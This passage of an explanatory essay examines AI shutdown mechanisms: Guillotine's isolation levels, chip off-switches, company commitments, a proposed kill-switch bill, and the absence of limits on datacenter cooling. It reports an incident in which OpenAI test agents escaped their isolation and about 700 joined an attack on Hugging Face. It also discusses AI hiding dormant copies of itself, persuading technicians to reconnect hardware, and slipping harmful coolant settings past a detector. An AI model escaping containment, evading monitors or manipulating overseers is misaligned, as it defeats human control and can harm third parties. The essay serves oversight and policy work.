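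The more destructive a safeguard is, the less likely anyone is to use it. Few owners would flood a datacenter worth billions of dollars because a detector of unknown accuracy had raised an alarm. Guillotine's milder levels address this problem well, since administrators can sever or disconnect a model first and reverse the decision if they were wrong. For whole countries, Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be readier to order a shutdown if they have prepared food supplies, medicines and backup power to limit the harm. Neither approach is a strong reason to include Guillotine's two most extreme levels. Those levels add protection mainly where someone might reconnect the cables against the owner's wishes, and equipment that can burn or flood a building endangers the people who work there.

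Shutdown also fails if the AI is running somewhere else. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), turning off the hardware works when people notice the danger in time, can trace it to machines they can reach, and can stop those machines without creating a greater hazard.

An incident in July 2026 shows how the second condition can fail even when the AI hasn't copied itself. Perez reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defenses ended the intrusion, and it took OpenAI four days to work out that its agents were responsible. An off-switch at OpenAI would not have helped Hugging Face, which couldn't tell whose machines were attacking it.

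Gruetzemacher warns that an AI that resists control might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, so people should find and remove these before lifting containment. The difficulty of doing so is a stronger reason to isolate an agent before it can spread than to give up on switches. A switch can still stop the machines it controls, and the agents that operate datacenters today mostly run on known hardware.

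Embedded switches would also take a long time to deploy. Petrie notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the chips already in use. An earlier design by Petrie could be ready sooner because it uses firmware and chips' existing security hardware, but a sophisticated attacker might need to defeat only one component. Scher and Thiergart describe another stopgap, a secure processor that engineers would attach to existing chips inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready for retrofitting in less than two years. They also note that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

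The hardest objection to settle is that no isolation would hold an AI far more capable than its builders. Scher and Thiergart list highly capable AI among the main difficulties for their proposals, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that in some situations people may be unable to regain control at all. But Gruetzemacher argues that people don't need to outsmart such a system if their safeguards rest on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have suggested using these limits to leave an AI with only risky methods, such as persuading people to help it.

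This reply is convincing about a disconnected cable, but much less so about a technician, whom a model could persuade to plug it back in. Mickens and colleagues want tamper-evident hardware and regular in-person inspections, partly to check that a model hasn't talked someone into adding equipment. The argument remains theoretical because nobody has built either the isolation or the AI in question, and it doesn't count against using these safeguards for today's agents.

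### What companies and lawmakers have committed to

The leading developers have made few written promises to stop a model that is already running. Perez examined the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found commitments to delay or halt development or to withhold a release, but none to shut down a running system. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September 2026, covers internal controls and audits but doesn't mention halting.

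Companies may be able to do more than they have promised. In August 2026, OpenAI was unsure whether Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It continued developing the model, but paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved it to isolated test environments with limited access to networks and tools.

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and other documents on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and none of the 40 covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. Perez then used two language models to classify about 1,200 reported incidents of AI harm. In 35 of them, an autonomous system was involved and a stop was possible but missing. Thirty of those lacked the technology to stop the system, and five lacked the legal authority. Most of the 30 involved vehicles and robots, so they are weak evidence about datacenters,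 but they suggest that authority to stop an agent is of little use without equipment that can do it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A company could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, and ignoring it could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving the work that depends on it to a backup. Moving the work to a backup would be essential for an agent that managed cooling.

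Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced their AI kill switch bill on July 23 (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) presents the bill as a reaction to the OpenAI incident, but the draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Congress has not passed the bill. It applies to companies that offer their models to others, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only to run its own datacenters. Perez notes that it also doesn't expressly require controls in the chips or the power supply.

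### Many designs for chips, few for cooling

| Proposal | What it would isolate or stop | Cooling and building controls |
|---|---|---|
| Guillotine | The model's processors, its connections and its cables | Destroys them at the highest level |
| Petrie's embedded off-switch | The AI chip | Not covered |
| Barnett and colleagues' 35 measures | Chips, datacenters, models and research | No specific measure |
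| Perez's six places to intervene | The model, tools, servers, chips and power | Not on the list |
| *AI Kill Switch Act* | The model and access to it | Only a general concern for critical infrastructure |

Most of these proposals are meant to stop a dangerous AI from computing or communicating, or to let governments check each other's AI projects. Chips and networks are the obvious places to act for those purposes, so it is understandable that the proposals focus on them and treat cooling as just part of the building.

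An agent that helps run the building could operate on a perfectly isolated Guillotine machine and still send a harmful coolant setting as an ordinary request. The hypervisor would pass the request on unless the detector flagged it as harmful. Neither the proposals in the table nor the SL5 draft specifies limits for pumps and valves that would hold if the detector were wrong.
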